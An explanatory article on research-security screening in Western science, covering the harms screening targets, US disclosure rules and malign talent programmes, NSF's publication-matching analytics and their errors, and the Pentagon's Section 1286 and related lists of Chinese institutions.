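# Research-security screening of visiting scientists and state-linked affiliations in Western universities and laboratories

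## What is research-security screening meant to prevent?

Research-security screening checks a person's or partner's affiliations, funding and conduct before or during a grant, appointment or visit, so that a funder or host can allow, restrict or refuse it. Governments, research funders, universities and laboratories across the West now do some screening. The US government defines research security broadly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), as protection against misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments. Most of the rules and data concern China.

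A case from Italy shows the kind of decision screening involves. In 2017 the Remote Sensing Laboratory at the University of Trento, which interprets images and radar signals from satellites and aircraft, hosted an engineer from China's National University of Defence Technology. That university answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces. *Chinese Military-Civil Fusion* (Lill, 2023), a brief written by a student at Tallinn University, reconstructs the visit from public records. The year before arriving, the engineer had co-written a paper on detecting small targets in infrared images, and its abstract opened with the value of such detection for "modern military defense or attack". In 2019, the last year of the stay, the engineer published on the same problem with the laboratory's director. Later publications suggest that the engineer moved to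 a military institute for nuclear technology in China.

Lill does not accuse the visitor of theft or of making a false statement, and the results appeared in an open journal. Whether Trento should have said no depends on which harm it wanted to prevent.

### Four different harms

The worry at Trento is the transfer of militarily useful knowledge. The Strategist's *China's military has one aim in sending its scientists to study* explains that remote sensing helps an army pick out targets, separate them from civilians and background clutter, and guide weapons to them. Anyone can read the published research, but a scientist who visits for two years can also use the group's equipment, consult its experts and learn what it tried and abandoned.

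The usual figures on the scale of such visits come from a single 2018 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Its main finding, according to Inside Higher Ed, was that the Chinese army had sponsored more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007, in fields such as cryptography, navigation and autonomous vehicles. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that Alex Joske, who wrote the report, said some had given their hosts the names of civilian universities. These figures count the people who travelled, but it is much harder to measure how much any of them improved a weapon.

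Theft of unpublished work need not have any military connection. A grant application sets out ideas and methods long before they reach a journal, and the scientists who review it promise to keep it confidential. *Enhancing the Security and Integrity of America's Research Enterprise*, a 2020 slide deck from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes a reviewer at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas who emailed applications to scientists in China and told one recipient to "keep it to yourself". The reviewer resigned.

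Most cases are less clear. JASON, a group of academics who advise the US government on security, reviewed classified and public evidence for the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science outside medicine. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), its report, concluded that some of what intelligence and police officers had taken for theft was ordinary sharing between a professor and a former trainee who had started a research group abroad.

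Double funding, where two sponsors pay for the same work, mainly cheats the sponsors. It often accompanies a conflict of commitment, in which a researcher owes time, results or loyalty to a second employer without the first employer's knowledge. The US government uses "conflict of interest" for the narrower case of a financial stake that could sway the research. In 2019 a federal court in Virginia convicted a researcher of conspiring to commit grant fraud. The researcher's American company had applied for federal grants for work already at least partly completed in China, while the researcher held an undisclosed five-year contract to direct an institute at a Chinese university. JASON worried about a less obvious case, in which a professor runs two laboratories on related topics and uses results from one to help the other win funding.

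Researchers may also be victims of foreign pressure. A sponsor can withhold a scholarship until the student reports on the host laboratory's work, or the student's family at home may lose privileges. Secrecy clauses make researchers especially vulnerable. A researcher who signs a contract that forbids disclosing its existence has probably broken the home university's rules, and the sponsor can later threaten to expose this. China's National Intelligence Law also obliges citizens and organisations to help the security services when asked. Intelligence officials gave JASON accounts of coercion, but JASON could not establish how often it happens.

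These harms call for different responses. Refusing a visit may stop know-how from leaving, but it does nothing about a peer reviewer who leaks. For a researcher under pressure, a safe place to report it matters more than a ban.

### Why an undisclosed tie proves so little

A screener almost never sees any of this happening and instead sees a tie, often one that somebody left off a form.

A materials scientist might apply for an American grant without mentioning a visiting professorship at a Chinese university. The scientist may have a second laboratory there, with a second grant for the same project. The work there may serve the Chinese army, or the contract may require secrecy. Or the post may be an honorary one with no duties, which the scientist forgot or thought nobody cared about. The omission looks the same in every case. University leaders told JASON that some professors wrongly believed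 they did not have to report consulting fees because they did the consulting outside working hours. According to a government audit cited by the Congressional Research Service, most US funding agencies did not ask applicants about non-financial conflicts of interest as of fiscal year 2018, so an omission from those years may not have broken any funder's rule.

Screening can also lead applicants to hide the information it is meant to uncover. JASON's members had heard anecdotal reports of foreign student networks advising applicants to leave hypersonics, acoustics or artificial intelligence off their visa forms. An applicant who follows that advice deceives a consular officer, but may only want to get a visa.

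A tie that everyone knows about can also carry a greater military risk than a hidden one. The name of the engineer's university, for example, identified it as military. A screener therefore has to judge both whether the person has been honest and whether their actual ties are acceptable. Evidence on one question does little to answer the other.

### Fundamental research and the 1985 directive

American policy long left most university science open. On 21 September 1985 President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly". The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development and product design.

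The main concern then was the Soviet bloc. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had found that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. Reagan's officials based the policy on that finding, though they added that the problem might grow as universities, government and industry drew closer. The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider doing so before it awards the grant. The directive provides no category for research that is unclassified but restricted.

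Scientists had fought for this and were pleased. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, Physics Today called the directive a milestone. But a commentator in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* thought the text and its covering memorandum left the administration a loophole for control. The directive does end with an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress has always been free to add some.

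Export law follows the same idea. If a laboratory in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national, the law treats this as an export, which may need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that technology is exempt if it arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication, provided the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions on it. An American laboratory can therefore generally work with Chinese nationals on open research without a licence.

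Research security fills this gap. Classification and export control govern information, whereas the newer rules mostly leave results open and concern whom researchers work for and what they have promised.

### Talent programmes and military-civil fusion

Two Chinese policies did the most to turn attention towards people, and one of them is recruitment. The US government defines a foreign talent recruitment programme as any effort that a foreign government or institution organises, manages or funds to recruit scientists, engineers or students, whatever their nationality and whether the post is full-time or part-time. This definition covers a great deal of respectable activity. JASON's examples of state recruitment include Germany's Humboldt fellowships and Britain's Rutherford Fund, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accepted that many countries run such programmes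 for legitimate purposes.

The concern is what the contracts require. The office's slides include terms requiring a researcher with a full-time American job to work abroad for nine months of the year, file two or three foreign patents within three years, or credit US-funded results to the foreign institution. Some recruits could not end the contract on their own. The best-known programme, China's Thousand Talents Plan, dates from 2008. By 2018 some Chinese organisers had been told to invite candidates by telephone or fax, as if to a conference, and to keep the plan's name out of writing. American officials picked these documents to illustrate a danger, so they are good evidence that such terms exist but not of how common they are. US law now has a separate category for "malign" programmes, which impose banned terms such as a duty to hide the contract.

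The other policy is military-civil fusion, China's national strategy for sharing technology, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Xi Jinping has called it "both a national rejuvenation strategy and a policy for strengthening the military", in Lill's translation. Universities are part of the strategy. In the report on its tracker of Chinese universities, the Australian institute ASPI counts at least 68 that officially belong to the defence system or answer to the state agency for defence industry. Seven, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, spend about half of their research budgets on defence work.

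Lill's argument that military-civil fusion makes collaboration with any Chinese institution, civilian or military, likely to strengthen China's armed forces seems too strong. A national strategy sets out what a government wants, and many academic scientists in China report, though only anecdotally, that party and state do not usually interfere in their work. ASPI's researchers, who are wary of China, call much of the collaboration "mutually beneficial". Western armed forces, including the Pentagon, also fund university science. Military-civil fusion is a good reason to look more closely at a university described as civilian, but it is not enough to show that working with that university would help the military.

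### From warnings to law

The FBI warned in 2011 and again in 2015 that foreign rivals were exploiting the openness of American campuses. By 2018 the science agencies were giving similar warnings. That August, Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, wrote to research institutions that foreign entities had "mounted systematic programs" to influence NIH researchers and peer reviewers. In the defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to work with universities against undue foreign influence.

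The National Science Foundation asked JASON whether some fields of fundamental research should be closed, and in December 2019 JASON advised against it. JASON found enough verified incidents to justify action and thought the situation was getting worse, but it described the scale of the problem as "poorly defined". It recommended that researchers disclose all their commitments, and that universities and funders treat a failure to disclose as they treat faked data.

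On 14 January 2021, days before leaving office, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum* 33 (NSPM-33). It directed funding agencies to have researchers disclose their posts, outside support and talent-programme contracts, and it directed government laboratories to vet foreign visitors. It also called for consular officers to be able to consider a visa applicant's past research, advisers and funding. Institutions receiving more than $50 million a year in federal science funding would have to run research-security programmes.

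The Biden administration kept the memorandum and issued guidance on it in January 2022. The Association of American Universities found the tone encouraging in *Valuing Both Open Scientific Inquiry and National Security*. Later that year, Congress wrote much of the scheme into law in the CHIPS and Science Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026) lists the main duties. Covered individuals, the key people on a federally funded project, must disclose talent-programme contracts, certify every year that they belong to no malign programme, and take annual security training.

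### The case for screening and the case for openness

Supporters' first argument for screening is fairness. Trump's science adviser, Kelvin Droegemeier, told the Washington Examiner that China "doesn't play by the rules of the game" and that everyone in the American system must, whether they come from Oklahoma or Beijing. On this view, American taxpayers fund open science expecting other countries to reciprocate, and a government that doesn't reciprocate gains the results while avoiding the cost and risk of the research. Security analysts add that an army pays for its scientists' years abroad to serve its own ends. The Chinese military's own phrase for the practice, which Joske's report took as its title, is "picking flowers in foreign lands to make honey in China". Legislators want stricter screening. In October 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, urged the Pentagon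 to update its list of institutions tied to the Chinese army (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions*, 2026).

Defenders of openness also argue from national security. They say the United States leads in science because it attracts talent and lets ideas circulate, and that it would lose more by closing up than it loses through leaks. JASON pointed out that about 83% of Chinese students earning American doctorates in science and engineering planned to stay in the United States. It also doubted that anyone could isolate a sensitive field. Artificial intelligence is used in biology, chemistry and mechanical engineering, and battery research draws on half a dozen disciplines, so restrictions would either miss sensitive work or cover most of the campus. Chinese state media make a similar appeal to American self-interest. In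 China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), experts warn that a longer Pentagon blacklist will substantially harm American research.

Both camps want disclosure and say they want to judge conduct, but they disagree about visitors who hide nothing. In 2020 Trump barred certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from student and exchange visas because of their links to institutions that support military-civil fusion, without requiring evidence that the individual had done anything wrong. JASON had insisted that Chinese scholars already in the United States "should be judged on their personal actions".

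Better numbers might narrow that gap, but they have been slow to arrive. Two years after JASON's report, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing charter, *Balancing Open Science and Security in the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2021), still listed the scale and scope of the risks among the matters needing clarification. A host in Trento's position has to guess for itself how much an engineer from a military university would learn in two years at the laboratory beyond what the journal articles would have taught.

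## What must researchers disclose, and how are omissions found?

American funding agencies begin with what researchers report about themselves. In November 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) released two standard forms, one mainly about a researcher's career and the other about money and time. In February 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, the White House told every agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research to require them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began only on 25 January 2026, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *NIH Implementation of Common Forms for Biographical Sketch*, and Harvard Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement* gives 7 May as the end of NIH's leniency period.

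### The Biographical Sketch

Covered individuals, called senior or key persons on the forms, fill in both. On NSF's *Common Form for the Biographical Sketch* (2023), they list their education, appointments, and publications or other products. An appointment is any titled academic, professional or institutional position, whether paid or unpaid, full-time, part-time or voluntary. The instructions name adjunct, visiting and honorary posts, so a title with no salary or duties still counts.

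The form covers posts outside the main employer only for the past three years. The University of Hawaii's medical school, JABSOM (2026), explains the NIH version slightly differently. It says applicants list outside professional appointments from the past three years, but academic and institutional appointments, which are usually with the main employer, from their whole career. If an applicant's honorary chair at a Chinese university ended five years ago, it isn't obvious whether they must list it, because the post is both academic and outside the main employer.

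### Current and Pending Support

Researchers use NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form* to list every active project and pending proposal, whatever the source, including funding that bypasses their university. For each one, they give the sponsor, location, total funding, aims and any overlap with the proposed project. They also state how many months a year they will spend on it, even if that time is unpaid. Adding up these months can reveal overcommitment that budgets would not show, such as when a researcher has promised nine months a year to a laboratory in Wuhan and eight to one in Ohio.

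Researchers must list non-cash support, such as laboratory space, equipment, data or staff, on the form if it is worth at least $5,000 and takes up some of their time. They must also list consulting if it involves research, if it is related to their own research and could affect funding, time or scientific integrity, or if the contract requires them to hide the relationship.

Under *Required Disclosures in NSF Proposals and Awards* (NSF, 2024), researchers must also report students, postdocs and visiting scholars whom an outside body supports. They list those who will work on the proposed project in a separate document on facilities, and those who will work on something else under current and pending support if there is an associated time commitment. An American host of an engineer like Trento's would thus have to report the visit if a Chinese sponsor were paying for it. Visiting graduate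 students would not normally fill in a disclosure form themselves.

NSF also lists what researchers may leave out: support that has ended, travel to a conference, teaching commitments, honoraria given only as a mark of esteem, and unrestricted gifts. Its definition of a gift includes equipment time, samples, research data and lodging, provided the giver expects nothing in return. Free time on a Chinese laboratory's microscope could be an exempt gift or a reportable contribution, depending on whether the laboratory expects something back.

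Both forms cover talent programmes, including contracts and any support that a programme sends through an intermediary. NSF also asks about applications to these programmes. NIH requires universities to submit copies of the contracts behind foreign appointments, with translations where necessary. Since 2 December 2025, NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025) has required universities to keep such contracts and provide them on request.

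### Who signs, and when

Researchers sign each form themselves, no more than twelve months before submitting it, and certify that it is current, accurate and complete. A false statement or an omission can lead to prosecution.

Congress also ordered updates during a grant, but agencies set the timing. NSF grantees report new support in their regular project reports. The Department of Energy's *Common Forms in SciENcv* has participants resubmit both forms if their status changes. The Pentagon gives a university five days to report that a covered individual belongs to a malign talent programme, according to the *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities.

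NSF's list of disclosure duties after an award covers support and talent programmes but not ordinary appointments. A grantee who accepts an unpaid honorary title in the second year of a project apparently need not tell NSF until the next application, whereas one with an Energy Department grant may have to file a new Biographical Sketch.

### What makes a programme malign

Covered individuals also certify that they are not party to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. Anyone who is party to one cannot serve as a covered individual on an NSF or NIH project. For NSF projects, a university official certifies that these people know of the duty and have complied with it, and the lead investigators repeat their own certification every year.

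The legal test comes from the CHIPS and Science Act and has two parts, both of which a programme must meet. One part concerns the bargain. The researcher receives something of value from a foreign government or institution, which may be money but may also be research funding, travel, an honorific title or a promise of promotion. In exchange, the researcher accepts at least one of these terms:

- transferring intellectual property, materials, data or other non-public information without authorisation, where a US organisation owns it or a federal grant paid for it;
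- recruiting other researchers or trainees into the programme;
- setting up a laboratory or company abroad, or taking a post there, in breach of the terms of a federal grant;
- being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances;
- taking on work that limits the person's capacity to carry out a federal grant, or that substantially duplicates it;
- applying for and winning money from the sponsoring government's funding agencies, with the foreign institution as recipient;
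- leaving the US employer or funder out of acknowledgements, contrary to their rules;
- hiding participation from the US employer or funder;
- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaches the terms of a federal grant.

The other part concerns the sponsor, which must be a foreign country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or an organisation based in one. A programme also meets this part if it or its sponsoring institution is on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions and talent programmes that it considers a threat to US research. A French fellowship with a secrecy clause might break a university's rules without being malign in this sense.

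For Chinese sponsors, though, the test reaches well beyond the Thousand Talents Plan. It covers any "program, position, or activity", and the last condition on its list is loosely worded. Read literally, it could make a professor's ordinary side job at a Chinese university count as a malign programme if the job created a conflict of commitment that the grant forbade.

NSF is revising its rules, and the draft exempts publishing, conference talks, open and reciprocal scientific exchange, and advising students. In *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance* (2026), the UC Office of the President welcomes those exemptions but objects that the draft's summary of the definition may be broader than the statute, and that the draft refers readers to a web page NSF could change mid-grant.

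The university system also objects to a passage of the draft that would have universities certify that none of their covered individuals is in a malign programme. It wants to certify only that it told these people of their duty and collected their signatures. It has an obvious interest in limiting its liability, but it is right about what it can know, since an employer usually has no way to discover a contract that the employee has agreed to hide.

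Funders have the same difficulty, because somebody who has promised a foreign sponsor secrecy may well sign a false form. The certification also covers only the day of submission, so a person who left a malign programme the week before can sign it truthfully. White House guidance lets agencies impose conditions because of past membership, but they have to learn of it first.

### From a published paper to a query

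Scientists' publications provide outside evidence of omissions because most papers list affiliations and funders. A researcher can leave a Chinese post off a disclosure form but still list it on an article because the Chinese university wants the credit.

NSF explained how it uses such evidence in its *Guidelines for Research Security Analytics* of June 2023. Its analysts look for employers named on papers but missing from proposals, funders thanked in papers but missing from the support form, and patents that grantees did not report. They take the publications from the commercial databases Scopus (Elsevier) and Web of Science (Clarivate), and the patents from the US Patent and Trademark Office. NSF's list of sources for 2021 and 2022 includes no foreign patent office, although some of the talent contracts that the White House published required foreign patents. It also omits CVs and the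 staff pages of foreign universities, which other investigators can search by hand.

A database search can mistake one researcher for another. In an invented case, Wei Zhang, a chemist at a university in Ohio, holds an NSF grant. The search finds a paper by a Wei Zhang that lists two addresses, the Ohio university and a defence university in Xi'an, and the chemist's form does not mention Xi'an. The paper's author is actually an engineer who spent two years in Ohio as a postdoc and then took a job in China. The two have different names in Chinese, 张伟 and 章薇, but both are romanised as Wei Zhang because romanisation drops the characters and usually the tones.

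NSF treats two records as belonging to one person if they share a persistent identifier, such as an ORCID number, or an email address plus a first name, last name or department. It also accepts matching first and last names if either the department or the institution matches. The chemist and the engineer share a name and a university, so their records count as a match despite their different fields.

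Chinese given names can also cause false matches, because NSF's rules ignore middle names. Many have two syllables, which some authors write as separate words. If a database stores the second syllable as a middle name, Xiao Ming Li and Xiao Hong Li will be matched as the same person.

A search for a scientist's romanised name can also miss papers signed with initials or with the name in Chinese characters. NIH has reduced this problem by requiring an ORCID number on its forms, but the number helps only if the paper includes it too.

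Institution names are just as hard to match. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, also appears in print as Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and as BUAA, and software that searches for one name may miss the others. "Northeastern University" may be in Boston or in Shenyang. Matching can also do little to identify visitors who name a civilian university instead of their own institution, as some of the Chinese military scientists in Joske's report did.

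NSF has announced that it will bar the work it funds from involving restricted organisations or their employees. The UC Office of the President points out that lists of these organisations generally do not name their staff, so universities would have to work out who is employed by one.

### When the match is right and the inference is wrong

Even if the software has found the right Wei Zhang and the right university, the difference between the paper and the form may be innocent. Papers can appear a year or more after the work and list the address where the author did it, so a 2026 article may record a post that ended in 2024. University web pages also go out of date. A department may leave a visiting professor listed for years because it gains nothing by removing the name.

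Acknowledgements often don't show who received a grant, because they usually cover the whole team. If six authors thank a Chinese funding agency, the grant may belong to one co-author in Shanghai, and the American on the paper may have received nothing. NSF's guidelines give the example of a programme officer who reads a grantee's new paper and notices thanks to a foreign funder that the grantee never disclosed. The officer is right to pass this on, but the grant may belong to a co-author.

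Courtesy appointments are harder to assess, because the researcher usually did leave something out. A Chinese university may give a visiting speaker the title of guest professor after two lectures, and omitting that title from the form is a breach. But an analyst who confirms the breach still doesn't know how much the post involved.

### Who may search, and who checks

At NSF, only the research-security office may run these searches. Programme officers, who manage the scientific review of proposals, may report something they come across in their ordinary reading. They may not go looking, raise the matter with the researcher or let it influence the review.

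The office calls each finding a "potential inconsistency". An analyst must check the match by hand before NSF reports the person or takes any adverse action. A careful analyst would probably recognize from their fields and co-authors that the two Zhangs are different people, but the rule only requires the analyst to confirm the matching criteria, which the Zhangs meet.

NSF may then write to the university's sponsored research office, which has 30 days to reply. NSF must explain in the letter that it is only verifying information and that the university should take no action beyond supplying it. NSF does not contact the researcher. An inconsistency counts as verified only once the university or NSF's inspector general confirms it. NSF may then share it with its lawyers, the inspector general or other agencies.

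This step should clear the chemist quickly, because personnel records will show two different employees. It works less well on a hidden contract, because a researcher who concealed one from NSF has quite possibly concealed it from the university too. The university then has little to send NSF beyond the researcher's own answer. Researchers also depend on their employer to present their side, though NSF encourages universities to tell it when a researcher disputes a finding and they cannot settle the matter. The UC Office of the President wants firmer guarantees before a software flag affects a grant, including notice, a chance to correct mistakes and a way to have the decision reconsidered.

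NSF bars its analysts from searching by nationality, citizenship or names common in a particular country. They may not pick out everyone with a French doctorate or look for collaborators with typical Israeli names. They can still search a whole year's awards for researchers who have published with institutions in a foreign country of concern.

Distinguishing a search by co-authorship from a search by ethnicity is sensible, since co-authorship is something a person does. But the permitted search will probably still pick out many Chinese-born scientists, who are more likely than their colleagues to work with people in China. Many of them also have the names that software most easily confuses, so a rule against searching by ethnicity does not stop the errors from falling mainly on one group.

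### Argus and the commercial products

Those errors are hard to estimate. NSF's guidelines contain no figure for how often a match turns out to be wrong or how many omissions the method misses. Counts of confirmed violations, such as NIH's, can't show how many omissions are missed because they exclude undetected ones.

In 2023 NSF bought publication data but analysed it itself, using general-purpose search software and programming languages. It has since funded a more ambitious effort, SECURE Analytics. *Research Security in Focus* (Barber, 2025), a talk by an NSF policy adviser, describes this as a $17.5 million project at Texas A&M University, with the Hoover Institution at Stanford and Parallax Advanced Research in Ohio as partners. The project is building a platform called Argus to gather and analyse data, and also offers training in risk assessment and reports on threats. As of June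 2025, Argus was due to begin beta testing that September.

Universities can also buy screening from companies such as Strider Technologies and Digital Science. Digital Science has also studied whether screening reduces risky ties, and it has a commercial stake in the answer. Vendors benefit when universities believe that hidden ties are common. They also have an incentive to flag too much, because missing a link to a Chinese military laboratory could embarrass the client and lose the vendor the contract. A false flag takes some of the client's staff time, but most of the other harm falls on the researcher, who isn't the customer.

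## How is a foreign institution judged to be a risk?

A disclosure form or a database search gives the screener the name of a foreign institution. Some names are enough to identify a risk, such as the National University of Defence Technology, where Trento's visitor came from. But most Chinese universities answer to the education ministry or a province, and many teach medicine and literature alongside engineering. A screener needs other evidence to find out what they do for the armed forces.

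### Signs of a military tie

Supervision is the easiest thing to check. The army's universities answer to the Central Military Commission. The Seven Sons of National Defence are civilian universities that answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees SASTIND, the state agency for defence industry. Dozens of other universities answer to the education ministry or a province but also receive support from SASTIND under an agreement. Such an agreement shows that the agency is interested in a university, though perhaps only in a few departments.

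Defence laboratories are more specific evidence because the Chinese state designates them for particular military fields. It places many of them at universities, and their English names can be misleading. Researchers at Xidian University's defence laboratory for antennas and microwave technology, for example, may also give their affiliation as the "Science and Technology on Antenna and Microwave Laboratory". The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes this among eight alternative names for the laboratory.

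Chinese universities also need a security credential before they can take on classified weapons work. The credential has three levels, and the highest covers top-secret projects. It shows that a university is allowed to do such work, but not how much it does.

Defence funding and graduates' jobs give a better idea of how much defence work a university does. The Seven Sons spend about half of their research budgets on defence. In 2019 ASPI reported that more than 10,000 of their graduates joined the defence research sector each year, just under 30% of those who found jobs. Few general universities publish a comparable figure for defence spending, and a small share of a very large budget can still pay for a lot of weapons research.

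The Seven Sons look military on all five tests, and all seven are on the Section 1286 list. But about half of their research is not for defence, and a mathematician at Beihang University may never have worked on a weapon. A foreign host usually can't tell whether a colleague does defence research, which is a good reason to be careful with the whole university.

These tests show which country's armed forces a university helps, but failing them is not evidence of misconduct, such as improperly taking something from a foreign partner. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology would fail the laboratory test because it runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon.

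### A general university with weapons laboratories

Shanghai Jiao Tong University is much harder to classify. The risk-data company Kharon reported that a national laboratory in its school of materials science had worked on hypersonic weapons, including components for anti-ship missiles. At least five of the university's schools hold licences recognising their contribution to "military quality" research and products. The university and the laboratory also had joint institutes and research ties with American universities and companies.

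Kharon sells this kind of information, so it gains when clients worry about hidden ties. Still, other people can try to check its claims about a named laboratory and a set of licences. Those claims give an American laboratory a strong reason to turn down a specialist in heat-resistant materials from that school, but very little reason to turn down a cardiologist from the same university's medical school.

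Kharon's evidence on Fudan University, also in Shanghai, is less direct. Fudan's School of Microelectronics lists military-civil fusion among its guiding goals. In July 2025 the university signed a cooperation agreement with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics Group, a chip company whose customers include the Chinese army. The stated goal is weak evidence because a Chinese department has good reason to profess a national policy. The agreement is better evidence because it links the university to a military supplier, though it doesn't link it to a weapon.

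### Four lists with different tests

Few hosts do this research themselves. They look the institution up, usually on one or more of four lists.

| | Purpose | Test | Who decides | Way off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1286 list** | Protect Pentagon-funded research | Any one of: a history of improper technology transfer, intellectual property theft or espionage; direction by a military or intelligence agency; recruiting foreigners to advance military or intelligence work, or hiding ties to defence or intelligence agencies; a serious risk of improper transfer of unpublished research | The Pentagon, at least once a year | No published appeal procedure |
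| **Entity List** | Control exports | Specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe an organisation acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so | A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, by majority vote | Written request to the committee, which must agree unanimously |
| **Section 1260H list** | Identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States | Ownership or control by the Chinese military, acting on its behalf, or contributing to the defence industry through military-civil fusion; plus commercial activity | The Pentagon, at least once a year | Request to the Pentagon or a lawsuit |
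| **ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker** | Help universities and governments assess partners | Researchers' judgement of supervision, laboratories, credentials and links to spying, expressed as a rating from low to very high risk | ASPI | No legal procedure |

A university can be put on the Section 1286 list if a military or intelligence agency directs it, but not merely for doing defence research or having a weapons laboratory. The Pentagon therefore presumably listed Shanghai Jiao Tong for past misconduct, for recruitment or concealment, or for posing a "serious risk". The last ground is a prediction, which gives officials wide discretion.

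The Entity List restricts what Americans may export, including technology, but does not generally forbid working together on open research. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a company can be put on the Section 1260H list only if it provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports, and operates directly or indirectly in the United States. The list is therefore more useful to a host for checking a visitor's corporate sponsor than for checking the visitor's university.

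The Pentagon sometimes removes companies from its lists. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi won a court order against its listing under an earlier law, and the Pentagon removed it. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case over the Section 1260H list in 2025. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 organisations to that list and removed ten (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). Some of the ten were subsidiaries of the shipping group COSCO (Takshashila Institution, *An Updated 1260H List*, 2026). Alibaba and Baidu reject the label "Chinese military companies" (Liu, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, 2026).

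ASPI's tracker, launched in 2019 with US State Department funding, covers nearly 100 civilian universities and about 50 military institutions. Its grades help a host decide how much scrutiny to apply, whereas American lists name institutions without grading them. But each grade covers a whole university, and an institution that thinks its grade is unfair can only try to persuade ASPI to change it.

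These differences now matter less for Pentagon grants, because the Department of War (2026) rules out fundamental research with organisations on any of 13 lists, including all three American ones in the table. Officials wrote most of those lists for trade, sanctions or procurement.

### The July 2026 update

On 23 July 2026 the Pentagon published a new Section 1286 list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The University of Illinois told its researchers that more than 25 of them were new, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Hangzhou Dianzi University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main network of state research institutes. Fudan and Shandong universities were also new. Eighty-eight of the 130 are in mainland China, according to *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026).

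Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, told China Daily that the update was "a watershed moment in US science policy". Simon thought Washington was becoming less willing to distinguish elite civilian universities from defence ones. That seems right, but the change began earlier. UC Irvine's *Institutions added to the 1286 list* shows that the Pentagon had added the University of Science and Technology of China, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Chongqing University in June 2025. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department under secretary, told Kharon that the government tends to use new powers this way, starting with targets that are easy to justify and then broadening the restrictions.

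The Pentagon justifies the list by the institutions' conduct. It announced that all 130 "have been confirmed" to engage in activities that make the misappropriation of US-funded research more likely. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, went further in a statement quoted in The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*, saying that every listed institution had "demonstrated problematic behavior" and that "in many cases" the Pentagon had documented the diversion of American research money.

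The serious charge of diverting grant money applies to "many cases", not all, and Frontado notes that the Pentagon gave no evidence against individual institutions. Outsiders can't tell whether Fudan diverted money, recruited for the army or merely posed a risk. The Pentagon may have to protect intelligence sources behind some of the evidence, but it could at least say which of the legal grounds each institution meets, which would help hosts a good deal.

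Scholars quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026) objected mainly to the resulting harm. Philip Altbach of Boston College argued that the best policy was to keep research ties with China and verify them, because Chinese research is improving. Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, asked in China Daily whether the aim was to prevent identifiable military uses, slow Chinese science or simply reduce contact. Simon added that American universities may also avoid unlisted Chinese partners, fearing that the Pentagon will list them later.

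The Chinese government rejects the list. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions* (2026), the commerce ministry says Washington is "overstretching the concept of national security" and making groundless accusations. It also says the United States is forcing its own research institutions to take sides, and that this will harm both countries. The ministry does not address the reports about Shanghai Jiao Tong's missile research, though the Pentagon has published no specific finding for it to answer.

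Some American legislators think the list is much too short. In an October 2026 letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 62 laboratories and 58 universities. Those 134 additions would more than double the list. He also nominated 22 talent programmes and the China Scholarship Council, the government body that pays for many Chinese students to go abroad.

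The letter's evidence includes military research and procurement, formal agreements with the defence industry, and joint supervision by SASTIND. This evidence mostly shows military ties, but the legal test also covers theft, concealment and risk to unpublished research. If joint supervision were enough for listing, the Section 1286 list would become a register of Chinese universities with defence connections. Congress could reasonably want such a register, but it would not show that every university on it had misbehaved.

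### One laboratory or the whole university

The Pentagon has been inconsistent about whether it lists a whole university or only part of one. It lists all of Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Shandong universities. It lists only a defence laboratory for multispectral image processing at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, one for light, strong structural materials at Central South University, and one for intelligent information processing at Shenzhen University. At Tsinghua University, it lists a centre for security and strategy. It has published no reason for treating the universities differently.

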